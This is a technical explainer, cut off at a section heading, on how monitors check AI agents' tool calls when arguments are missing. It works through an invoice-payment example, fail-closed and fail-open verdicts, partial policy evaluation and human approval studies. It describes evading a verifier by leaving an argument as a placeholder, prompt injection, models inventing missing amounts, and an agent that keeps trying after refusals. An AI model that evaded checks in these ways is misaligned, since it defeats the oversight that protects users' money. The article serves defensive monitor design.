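# Checking an AI agent's tool calls before they run when some arguments are still unknown

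## Tool calls, the monitor, and how an argument can be missing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as those for looking up a record, editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. The model produces only text, so the agent can affect the outside world only through these requests. The monitor is a component that checks every request and can stop bad ones before they run. The rules it uses to permit or refuse a call are its policy.

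Useful rules are mostly about arguments. A company that gives an agent its payment tool wants to limit how much the agent pays and to whom, and the monitor can apply such a limit only to an amount and an account that it has. Quite often it doesn't have them yet. Take an agent whose job is to pay the September invoice from a supplier called Northwind. Its plan is two lines long:

```
inv = get_invoice("Northwind", "2026-09")
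pay(to = inv.account, amount = inv.total, memo = <text by the model>)
```

The company's policy permits payments of at most 500 to accounts in its vendor register, and larger ones only with approval. In symbols, the monitor permits `pay` if and only if

```
to ∈ Register  and  (amount ≤ 500  or  approved)
```

The rule does not involve the memo. The invoice turns out to be for 480, so the payment is allowed if the account is in the register. But the plan contains neither the amount nor the account number, so a monitor that has only the plan cannot yet apply the rule.

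### The agent loop

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the loop as an algorithm for a runtime, the program around the model that executes its tool calls. The runtime assembles a context from the user's request, the conversation history and the descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a final response, which ends the loop, or one or more tool calls. The runtime checks each call and allows it, denies it or asks the user or host application to confirm it. It runs the calls that are allowed or confirmed, adds their results to the context and returns to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds. If it denies a call, it adds a notice to the context so the model can take the denial into account in its next attempt.

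In this algorithm, the runtime decides whether to allow each call in a round before it runs any of them. If the model requested `get_invoice` and `pay` in the same round, the monitor would have to decide on the payment before the invoice had been fetched. The usual workaround is for the model to request the invoice, read it, and copy the figures into a payment call in the next round, which is simple but slow.

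As data, a tool call is a small record. OpenAI describes function calls as functions that the developer defines and the model calls with strongly typed arguments. The developer supplies a name, a description and a schema that lists the parameters and their types. The payment, once the model has read the invoice, might look like this:

```
{"name": "pay",
 "arguments": {"to": "NW-2201", "amount": 480, "memo": "Northwind, September"}}
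```

The schema can require `amount` to be a number, but the policy determines whether 480 is acceptable for this user and this account.

### Where the monitor sits

"Monitor" is short for reference monitor, a term from operating-system security. Anderson (1972) described the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson was concerned with a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent that has read a document with planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection) is in much the same position, because it has legitimate access but its behaviour is open to doubt.

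Anderson put three requirements on the mechanism that validates each access:

1. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check has no need to pass it.
2. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no basis for claiming that it works in all cases.

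He illustrated failure with a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was also far too big to verify as a monitor itself. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a control with the same three requirements from the current catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute.

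For agents, a tamper-proof monitor must first of all sit outside the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model's plan cannot be trusted, so prompt instructions cannot enforce the policy. In *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents with its own monitor, the agent may submit calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals, and the path from the monitor to the tool also needs protection. *Agenra* also addresses the size requirement. The core that checks the calls is a compiled program written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and its functions come with proofs.

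Whether a monitor is "always invoked" depends on what counts as an invocation. AWS's monitor sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway evaluates policy only for tools and always allows the protocol's prompts and resources. The policy would therefore never check an invoice that reached the agent as an MCP resource. *Kairos* (2026) criticizes monitors at the point of dispatch, where a call leaves the agent for the tool, more broadly because they see only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* puts its monitor on the host machine at the input/output layer, where every event passes in both directions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also works below the tool call, intercepting system calls, the requests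 a running program makes to the operating system. Monitoring at this lower level gives better coverage, but a payment there is a series of bytes on a network connection, without an argument called `amount`. *AgentBouncer* also uses a language model to decide requests that its prepared profile does not cover, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's third requirement.

### From a call to an authorization request

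A gateway has to convert the call into a request that it can check against a policy. AWS's *Policy Overview* uses a refund tool as an example. The gateway receives the tool call and a signed token that identifies the user, and uses them to build a request with four parts. The principal is the user, the action is the tool's name, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the arguments, such as an order number and an amount of 450. AWS's sample rule permits the user "refund-agent" to make refunds under 500, so this request passes. The gateway denies a request if no rule matches, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any matching "permit" rules.

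Some of the four parts are more reliable than others. AWS points out that the model cannot invent or alter a claim in the token, while the arguments come from the model. Northwind can therefore rely on the identity of the clerk behind the agent, but `to`, `amount` and `memo` are whatever the model wrote. The policy has little other information to use. AWS's *Schema constraints* limits ordinary rules to the tool's input parameters, with no new entity types, so the vendor register would have to be written into the policy as a list of accounts. An approval could arrive as a claim in the token.

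### Five moments for a decision

The gateway in AWS's walkthrough rules on a finished call. It could also rule earlier or later, and what it has to go on changes a good deal:

| Moment | What the monitor has of the payment |
|---|---|
| Tools are listed | The user's identity and the tool's name |
| A plan is written | The order of the two calls, the constants "Northwind" and "2026-09", and the names `inv.account` and `inv.total` |
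| The model writes the call | The characters written so far |
| Dispatch | The account number, 480 and the full memo |
| After the tool returns | All of that, and the tool's result |

AWS's gateway lists tools before the agent makes any call. It shows the agent a tool if the policy would permit a call to it under some circumstances. It checks this by partial evaluation, which means evaluating the policy on the known values and simplifying what is left. So `pay` is listed for anyone who could ever make a permitted payment, but this does not mean that a payment of 480 to a particular account would be permitted. Listing helps by leaving out the other tools, since the model has no reason to try calling a tool it has not seen. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction between registration (the model can see the tool) and authorization (this call may run).

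A plan shows the monitor how calls are connected, but not the values they will use. For example, the monitor can determine that `pay` comes after `get_invoice` and takes its amount from that call's result, which it couldn't determine from either call alone. However, not all agents write plans.

The values arrive in pieces as the model writes the call. If the text so far ends in `"amount": 48`, the number might stop there or go on to 480 or 4800. Each way of filling in everything that is missing is a completion of the call. The monitor can already permit the call if the policy would permit every completion, or refuse it if the policy would refuse every completion. If the policy would permit some completions and refuse others, the call is undecided. The monitor also treats a call as undecided when it cannot tell which case applies. Once the amount reaches 4800, no further digit can bring it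 back under the limit of 500, so the payment can be permitted only with an approval.

Most monitors approve or refuse a call at dispatch, because its arguments are complete by then. Someone could still swap the account number after approval. To prevent this, *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the tool name and arguments at the check, computes it again just before invoking the tool, and refuses the call if the two hashes differ.

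After the tool returns, the monitor also has its result. Jin and colleagues' runtime redacts or normalizes results before the model reads them. AWS lets policies refer to a tool's output only in combination with guardrails. Its newer policy language, Dogwood, has a special form of condition for guardrails, and AWS describes the language as compatible with the older Cedar. A check at this point is too late for `pay`, because the money has gone, but after `get_invoice` it can still stop the payment.

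### Four ways for information to be missing

A placeholder is a name used in an argument for a value that will be supplied later, like `inv.total` in the plan. The runtime replaces it with the value, usually without going back to the model. The monitor has the name and often enough information to infer the value's likely source.

A pending output is the result of an earlier call that has not yet returned. In the example, `inv.total` is a placeholder for a pending output once `get_invoice` is running. Before `get_invoice` starts, the placeholder exists but no output is pending. A pending output can also matter to a decision that involves no placeholder. If the policy capped the number of payments per day, for example, the monitor would have to rule on a second payment without knowing whether the first had gone through. *Agenra* handles this by counting every permitted attempt against the quota,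 even if the outcome is unknown.

The memo, by contrast, is missing because the model has not written it yet, so neither a running call nor a lookup will supply it. It also has no natural list of acceptable values. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that compares an agent's calls with earlier harmless runs, separates arguments by whether such a list is useful. A list of known good values is useful for recipients, accounts and file references, which come from a finite or slowly changing pool, but not for message bodies and URLs, which change with every call. In the payment, `to` belongs with the accounts and `memo` with the message bodies. The present policy does not depend on the memo, so its absence does no harm here, but it would matter under a rule against confidential text in memos.

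Finally, an argument's text can be complete while its effect is unknown. If the agent ran a script that pays all open invoices, the monitor would have the full command but not the amounts or accounts. Waiting does not help here, as it does in the other three cases.

When a call stays undecided, the monitor can refuse it (fail closed) or permit it (fail open). Neither option is attractive for an invoice of 480 that the policy would have allowed.

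### Why agents defer arguments at all

The loop that reads each result before writing the next call avoids placeholders altogether, and for a monitor at dispatch it is the convenient case. Its drawback is cost. A model behind an ordinary programming interface keeps no memory between requests, so the runtime sends the whole history again each time. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, worked out the bill. Let C be the standing instructions, S the worked examples, Q the question, and T, A and O the model's thought, action and observation at each step. Over k steps the number of input tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and that providers charge for) is

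```
k·(C + S + Q)  +  Σ (k − j)·(Tj + Aj + Oj),   for j = 1 … k−1
```

With five steps, the model reads the first step's output four more times. The sum grows with the square of the number of steps.

Xu and colleagues instead had the model write the whole plan before any tool runs. A planner lists the steps and gives each result a numbered name, `#E1`, `#E2` and so on, which later steps can use in their arguments. Workers then run the tools and fill in the results, and a solver receives everything once at the end. The instructions and the question appear in the prompts about twice, and each result about once. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that take several lookups, this method used 1,986 tokens per question, compared with 9,795 for ReAct, the standard step-by-step method of the time. Its accuracy was higher than ReAct's on all six public benchmarks, by 0.4 to 7.2 points.

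Their worked examples also show how little a plan guarantees about what ends up in a placeholder. In one, the planner looks up the singer Melanie C on Wikipedia and passes `#E1` to the next step as context. The search fails, so `#E1` holds an error message with a list of similar titles. The next step, a language model, still gives the right answer. A payment tool that received an error message as its account number would be less able to recover.

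Kim, Moon and colleagues (*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, 2023) also wanted speed. Asked how far Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's, their planner writes two searches and a calculation that uses `$1` and `$2` as placeholders for the search results. The searches run in parallel. The Task Fetching Unit, a simple queue with no language model, then replaces the placeholders with the real outputs and sends off the calculation. The paper reports speedups of up to 3.7 times over ReAct and cost savings of up to 6.7 times.

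A monitor could be placed right after that substitution, where it would see only complete calls. Checking the plan itself is harder in this design. To save more time, the planner can stream its tasks, so that the first ones run before it has written the last. The monitor then can't check the whole plan before any of it runs. The system can also send intermediate results back to the planner for a new plan, which would need a new check.

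Current products have mostly replaced the numbered names with program variables. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* gives the same reasons as the planners of 2023: every ordinary call requires a full pass through the model, and intermediate results accumulate in the context, useful or not. With Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes code that calls the tools from inside a container. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* uses JavaScript in an isolated runtime and supports loops, conditions and parallel calls. The blog post *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026) dates OpenAI's feature to the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026.

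The two lines for Northwind are already almost such a program. When the code reaches a tool that the developer's application runs, Anthropic's system stops and sends the application an ordinary tool call, with a field that identifies the code behind it, so the monitor still gets 480 and an account number at dispatch. But the model wrote the payment call without having seen the invoice, so nobody has looked at the figures by the time they reach the monitor, and the memo is either text written before the invoice arrived or a template with blanks. OpenAI recommends direct tool calls where each result needs fresh judgment from the model or the work requires approval. That would cover a payment above 500, but the agent learns whether the invoice is above 500 only after the program has started.

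### Six approaches

1. The monitor can require complete arguments and make `pay` wait until the invoice is there.
2. It can decide what the known values settle and keep the remainder as a condition, for example that the total must come out at 500 or less.
3. It can verify the whole plan before the first call runs, for any invoice that might come back.
4. It can judge a value by its provenance, the record of the sources behind it, and accept an account number from the accounting system where it would reject one from an email.
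5. It can constrain the model during writing, so that an account outside the register cannot appear in the call in the first place.
6. It can let the call run and withhold or undo its effects, as *Kairos* does when it holds back an outgoing action while the agent carries on.

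## Requiring complete arguments before a decision

The simplest way to handle a missing argument is to wait for it. The monitor does not decide whether to allow `pay` while the call still contains `inv.account` and `inv.total`. Once the invoice comes back, the call contains an account number and a total of 480, and the monitor applies the company's policy as written.

The policy then never has to deal with unknown values, so the code that evaluates it can stay small, as Anderson's third requirement specifies. The same call, under the same policy and vendor register, always gets the same verdict, so an auditor who has all three on record can rerun the check months later. The check is also fast. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for a gateway between models and their tools, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds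 to respond.

Requiring complete arguments changes nothing for many agents, because in the usual loop, which *ChainFuzzer* (2026) also describes, calls are already complete when they reach the monitor. Only agents that use placeholders have to wait for the missing values.

### From placeholder to dispatch

The procedure has five steps:

1. The runtime replaces each placeholder with its value, so `inv.total` becomes 480.
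2. The monitor normalizes the arguments, which means converting each one to a single standard form. The invoice might give the account as `nw 2201` where the register has `NW-2201`.
3. The monitor evaluates the policy on the normalized values.
4. It computes a digest of the call (another word for a hash) and attaches the verdict to it.
5. Just before dispatch it computes the digest again, and it sends the call only if the two match.

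The tool has to receive the normalized call, not the original text. Otherwise the monitor and the tool might parse the same text differently, and the verdict would apply to a call that never ran. Shell commands are prone to this because they pass through several programs before they run. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows for six developers over 11 weeks. About a quarter of them, 11,982, contained something that could cause them to change before running, such as a quotation mark or a backslash in an argument. This figure doesn't show how many did change, but it suggests that the digest should cover the call as late as possible before it runs.

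When a person gives the verdict, UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* add three things to the digest: the approver's identity, a 15-minute expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that the system accepts only once. Without the nonce, the agent could use one approval to pay Northwind's 480 twice, since both calls would have the same digest. In the slides, the program also rechecks the facts behind the approval at execution, because they can change without changing the digest of the arguments.

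### Why the check has to follow substitution

Suppose the monitor ran the policy on the text of the plan instead. The account would be the string `inv.account`, which is not in the register, so the monitor would refuse a payment that it should permit. This error is inconvenient but safe. If the policy used a list of blocked accounts, the error would be unsafe, because `inv.account` would not be on the list and the monitor would permit the payment whatever account the invoice turned out to contain.

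Numeric checks are also unreliable when a placeholder stands in for an unknown amount. In JavaScript, if `amount` is the text `"inv.total"`, both `amount <= 500` and `amount > 500` are false. A monitor that permits payments only when `amount <= 500` is true will therefore block this payment, while one that refuses payments only when `amount > 500` is true will allow it.

A placeholder inside a longer text is riskier still, because the fixed part can look harmless. Ardur, an open-source project that places a verifier between agents and their tools, gives the example of the file path `/tmp/{user_input}/report.csv`. It begins with `/tmp/`, so it satisfies a rule that confines the agent to that directory. But if the missing part is `../home/clerk`, the path leads to `/home/clerk/report.csv`, since `..` means "go up one directory". The monitor can detect this only if it has the value before it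 normalizes the path.

Taking the digest before the values are known doesn't help either, because a digest of `pay(to = inv.account, amount = inv.total)` covers the names `inv.account` and `inv.total`, which are the same whether the invoice comes to 480 or 48,000.

### Ardur's third verdict

A monitor that requires complete arguments must still handle incomplete calls. A reviewer raised this problem with the Ardur project, noting that the arguments of model-written calls are often unknown when the verifier has to decide. The project responded with a design document.

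Ardur's verifier returns `compliant` or `violation` when it has enough evidence to decide. It returns `insufficient_evidence` when it cannot resolve part of the call, for example because an argument depends on another tool's pending output. By default, it then fails closed and issues a signed receipt that records the missing evidence.

The specification, Ardur's *Verifier Contract v0.1*, forbids the verifier from reporting `insufficient_evidence` as `compliant`, or from making up a placeholder value to reach `compliant`. It also forbids treating `insufficient_evidence` as a violation, because missing evidence does not prove bad intent. The separate verdict lets an auditor distinguish the calls the verifier approved from those it could not judge. For complete calls, the receipts that Ardur (2026) describes include a hash of the arguments and a digest of the invocation.

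A deployment can opt out of the default with the `fail-open-with-attestation` setting. The call then runs, but its receipt still carries `insufficient_evidence` and records what the verifier did not evaluate. Ardur suggests this option for uses such as internal analytics, where agents routinely make speculative calls. For calls whose effect depends on the response, such as a query to another language model, Ardur adds a second verdict after execution.

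The opt-out has a weakness because the verifier, in the pseudocode of Ardur's contract, checks that all required fields are present before it checks the policy. Suppose the company has made the account a required field and has chosen the opt-out. The verifier returns `violation` for a payment to an account outside the register and blocks it. If the same payment has a placeholder for the account, the verifier returns `insufficient_evidence` and lets it run, and the runtime fills in the account later. An agent following a planted instruction can therefore get the payment past the verifier by leaving the account out.

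*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a similar system for company agents, rules this out with a principle it calls evidence monotonicity, under which missing evidence can never improve a decision. Ardur's default satisfies the principle because the verifier blocks the payment either way, but the opt-out violates it.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) goes further and restricts what can trigger the third verdict. Its gate returns PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, and it may return INCAPACITY only if the invocation was malformed or a reference file is absent or unreadable. It must return REJECT for an empty submission, because "there was nothing to check" is already a finding. By that standard, the gate should reject a payment call without an amount, at least when the agent could have waited for the invoice. The standard seems right for arguments that the agent controls, but it is harsh when the agent can't get the amount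 because the invoice system is down.

Ardur's default also blocks more than it needs to. Ardur's contract in principle lets a verifier that sees only part of a call answer `compliant` if it can prove that the missing part is irrelevant to the policy. But the contract has portable implementations assume that they have no such proof. A payment could therefore fail because the model had not yet written the memo, even though the company's policy does not mention memos.

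Ardur's design document calls for the verifier to report what was missing when it refuses a call. The contract, however, limits the reasons users see to a short fixed list and sends the details to an audit log, because detailed denials can leak information. An agent that receives only `insufficient_evidence` has to guess which argument to resolve. In the UT Austin slides, a blocked action instead returns the reason, the state the system observed and a proposal for the next attempt. This is clearly more useful when an invoice total is missing, and it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning that `amount` was empty.

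The gateway built by Yuan and colleagues also has three answers (allow, block and pending), but its `pending` means waiting for a person. The gateway holds high-risk calls for a reviewer and checks for a decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes. The agent is suspended in the meantime, and no tool runs. In Northwind's case, if `pay` were pending because `get_invoice` had not run, the suspension would also stop `get_invoice`, and the amount would never arrive. A monitor that waits for values has to hold back `pay` alone and let `get_invoice` run.

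The same gateway searches nested arguments to a depth of 32 levels and reads at most 10,000 pieces of text. If either limit cuts the search short, the gateway flags the call as suspicious. Yuan and colleagues report that it stopped all 48 attacks in their own test set, including one with its payload 50 levels down, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls.

### How many calls are complete?

Failing closed would be impractical if many calls arrived incomplete. According to Ardur's design document, few do, since most argument values are concrete by the time a call leaves the agent, and tests with several models and three agent frameworks (LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen) confirmed this. But in May 2026 the numbers were in a private repository, with a promise to publish them later.

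The project's other public documents from that time do not contain them either. Ardur's *Roadmap* listed "benchmark-heavy material" as not yet public. Ardur's README reports that, during attacks on the verifier, the verifier evaluated 143 tool calls, permitted 63 and denied 106 (which adds up to 169), but the README does not count incomplete calls. The closest evidence is in Ardur's *Proof & Test Results*, where two models wrote software through the verifier, one with 35 calls and the other with 4, and the verifier denied none of them. If it ran with the default setting, all 39 calls were complete. This is weak evidence that incomplete calls are rare, because zero out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%, even if the calls were independent. Agents writing new files also probably need another call's output as an argument less often than some other agents do.

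There seems to be no independent count of calls with missing arguments. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* has a large collection of real calls, but it covers calls that change rather than calls with missing arguments. *SAP* (2026), which generates synthetic training conversations, defines a related measure, the fraction of arguments whose value first appeared in an earlier turn. This fraction measures dependence on earlier turns, so it includes an account number that the model copied from an earlier result, even though that call is complete.

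The claim that most calls are complete is plausible, because the design of the usual loop almost guarantees it. But a company can infer little from this about agents that write whole plans or programs, the agents for which the question matters.

A complete argument may also be invented. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an experiment with ambiguous instructions in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing required parameters instead of asking the user. A monitor that requires an amount may therefore receive an invented one. If Northwind's August invoice was for 450, the model could write `amount = 450` for September without opening the new invoice, and the company's policy would permit it. Ardur prevents later changes by making the agent commit to its arguments with a cryptographic key, but the agent can still commit to an invented amount.

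A second language model could judge whether the amount is right. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) finds that such judges accept correct values much less often when those values aren't directly visible in their input, such as an ID from an earlier tool result. Giving the judge the full history narrows the gap. The genuine amount, 480, is such a value, so a judge that saw only the clerk's request and the payment might well reject it.

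### Rules about arguments that never arrive

An argument may also never arrive, because the tool has no such parameter. Suppose a company's rules permit `pay` only if its `invoice_id` is on a list of open invoices, but the tool takes only `to`, `amount` and `memo`. The monitor would block every payment, however long it waited.

A language model can easily make mistakes like this when it translates a written policy into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that checks for them before the rules take effect. A language model translates each clause of the policy into candidate rules five times. A pass that uses no language model then compares the candidates with the tools' schemas. If a tool accepts none of the arguments a rule reads, the pass removes the rule from that tool. It found this fault in 8 of 79 candidates for an airline's customer-service policy and in 1 of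 53 for a retailer's.

The pass also found other faults, such as a candidate rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the only tools that could identify a customer. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones. After the compiler had merged duplicates and dropped rules that too few of the five runs produced, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues enforced these rules on simulated customer conversations, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

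The pass checks whether a rule can work, but not whether it is the right rule. One telecom policy tells staff to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

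NOMOS has two types of rule. A precondition blocks a call until some condition holds, and a prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds. If the monitor lacks the relevant fact, a precondition therefore blocks the call, but a prohibition lets it through. As in the blocked-accounts problem, a company can set its monitor to fail closed and still have rules that fail open. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

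Making everything fail closed can also keep an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues also adapted their compiler to AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, where some prohibitions never took effect because the tool lacked the argument they were meant to check. The compiler replaced these with a broader rule that checks every argument naming a target. On tasks in the Slack messaging service, successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

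One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is close to the Northwind case. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the file that contains the bill. The rules permit payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. So in this task the monitor stops both payments to the attacker's account and the real payment.

### Refusing, permitting or waiting

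The better default depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the payment to Northwind will turn out to be forbidden once its arguments are complete. A forbidden payment costs the company 10,000 if it goes through, a permitted one is worth 50, and waiting for the invoice costs 1. If the monitor waits, it can refuse a forbidden payment, and the company loses only the cost of waiting.

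| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Permit now | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 10,000 = 49 − 200 = −151 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.98 × 50 − 1 = 49 − 1 = 48 |

Waiting wins by a wide margin, and the result is not sensitive to the 2%. Write p for the chance that the completed call is forbidden, L for the loss, B for the benefit and c for the cost of waiting. Then:

```
permit now beats waiting    if  p·L < c            (here, p below 0.01%)
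permit now beats refusing   if  p·L < (1 − p)·B    (here, p below about 0.5%)
waiting beats refusing      if  c < (1 − p)·B      (here, p below 98%)
```

When a call can do little harm, permitting it at once can be better than waiting. If the loss were 10 instead of 10,000, permitting at once would be worth 49 − 0.2 = 48.8, slightly more than waiting. This is the best argument for Ardur's opt-out, and it applies to calls such as read-only queries on a company's own data, provided that reading the data is harmless.

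However, p depends on the default. If incomplete calls run, an attacker has a reason to make forbidden calls incomplete, so if 2% of incomplete calls are forbidden under a fail-closed monitor, the share might be far higher under a fail-open one.

Sometimes the monitor can't wait:

- The value may come into existence only through the call itself, as with the script that pays all open invoices.
- The monitor may be holding up the call that would supply the value. If the model requested `get_invoice` and `pay` in the same round of Jin and colleagues' loop, a monitor that waited for `inv.total` before finishing the round would wait forever.
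- A deadline may pass first, for instance if the payment is due today and the invoice system is down.

The comparison is then between −151 and 0, and the monitor should refuse.

In the second case the refusal does little damage, because the model can read the invoice and resubmit the payment in the next round, which has the same effect as waiting but takes longer. But an agent may instead respond to a refusal by trying something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. The zero for refusing is therefore slightly too favorable, though hardly by enough to make permitting attractive.

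### Asking a person

The obvious alternative for an undecided call is to ask someone. Recent evidence on how people answer such questions is discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

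The data comes from the vendor, Anthropic, which published it to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the direction of the result fits other sources. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, not trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

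The content of the approval prompt matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, an agent reconciles supplier invoices and may send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes it copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can detect the problem only from the file's history.

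The volunteers saw one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. The last column below applies the approval rates to the Northwind example, with a 2% chance of a forbidden payment and the same gains and losses as before:

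| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | −65 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | −43 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | −22 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | −6 |

Each step is an improvement, but even the best prompt is slightly worse than refusing, which is worth 0. That doesn't include the reviewer's time, a median of 33 seconds for the best prompt. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, the value would be about −124, even if people approved every safe payment. These results depend on the invented stakes, and a smaller loss would favour asking. Hossain and colleagues also call their study exploratory; it had 20 people per prompt, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

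The first two rows are the closest evidence for a call with a missing value, because its reviewer is in roughly the position of someone who has not seen the exact arguments. The match is imperfect, since a prompt that displays `amount = inv.total` at least makes it clear that the amount is unknown, though no study seems to have tested whether people notice this. Hossain and colleagues' own monitor has a separate verdict for missing evidence and, in the configuration they tested, blocks those calls along with the violations instead of leaving them to the reviewer. With this monitor in place, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

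A person can still judge some things about an incomplete call. The clerk at the company knows whether Northwind is a supplier, whether it delivered anything in September and whether the agent should be paying bills at all. People may well be better at such questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although users may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety. But the clerk cannot judge whether the amount is 480 or 48,000, or whose account the money will go to.

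This makes it hard to say what the clerk's approval covers. According to the slides from UT Austin, an approval applies to one exact effect and never to a goal. Suppose the clerk approves `pay(to = inv.account, amount = inv.total)`. If the system binds the approval to a digest of the call, the digest changes when the runtime fills in the values, so the approval lapses and the system has to ask again. If the system instead carries the approval over to the completed call, the clerk has in effect approved paying any amount to any account. If the agent runs at night, nobody answers the prompt, and according to the slides the system must never treat the lack of an answer as permission.

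The clerk could approve something narrower than the goal but broader than one exact call, such as a payment of up to 500 to any account in the register. The clerk can sensibly approve this without seeing the invoice, but it is a condition, so the monitor has to store it and check the account number and the amount of 480 against it once they are known.

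## Deciding what is known and leaving a condition for the rest

"A payment of up to 500 to any account in the register" is a condition on values that are still unknown. The clerk could write it by hand, or the monitor can derive it from the policy. Before the invoice arrives, the monitor already has the user's identity, the name of the tool and any approval for a larger payment. It can apply the policy to these facts and keep whatever still depends on the missing values as the condition. Sometimes the result doesn't depend on the missing values, so the monitor can decide at once.

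### Three possible answers

Let K be the known part of a call and C(K) the set of its completions. The policy permits or refuses each completion x, so the monitor's answer depends on which verdicts occur:

```
V(K) = { policy(x) : x in C(K) }

V(K) = {permit}            permit now
V(K) = {refuse}            refuse now
V(K) = {permit, refuse}    undecided
```

Completions of the plan as the agent wrote it can get either verdict, because the policy permits a total of 480 to an account in the register and refuses 48,000 without an approval. If only the memo is missing, every completion gets the same verdict, so the monitor can permit a payment that Ardur's default would have blocked.

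If the monitor fails to consider a completion that can occur, it may permit a payment that the policy forbids, so it should include any completion it can't rule out. Including completions that can never occur, such as account numbers in an impossible format, may leave a call undecided unnecessarily.

The monitor can't go through the completions one by one, since the amount alone has far too many possible values. It has to work on the rules instead. In Cedar, the open-source policy language behind AWS's gateway, a true "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and refusal is the default. The company's policy fits into one rule of each kind:

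```
permit pay   when  amount ≤ 500 or approved
forbid pay   when  to is not in Register
```

While values are missing, a rule can be true, false or open, where open means that it still depends on them. Cedar's source code combines the rules as follows. One true "forbid" rule is enough for a firm refusal, and so is the absence of any "permit" rule that is true or open. A firm permit needs at least one true "permit" rule and no "forbid" rule that is true or open. Everything else stays undecided. For a payment without an approval, this gives:

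| What the monitor has | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither account nor amount | open | open | undecided |
| An account outside the register | open | true | refuse |
| An account in the register | open | false | undecided |
| The amount 480 | true | open | undecided |
| The amount 4800 | false | open | refuse |
| 480 and an account in the register | true | false | permit |

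Early decisions will mostly be refusals, because a single fact can settle a refusal, while a permit has to wait until every "forbid" rule is known not to apply. Early refusals are still useful, because an application with half a request may not want to look up the other half if the answer will be no anyway. The notes of a meeting about the feature, *Partial Evaluation Cedar Meeting*, list this as a "hopelessness" check. For example, if the person behind the agent has no right to make payments at all, the agent doesn't need to open Northwind's invoice.

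### From the policy to the residual

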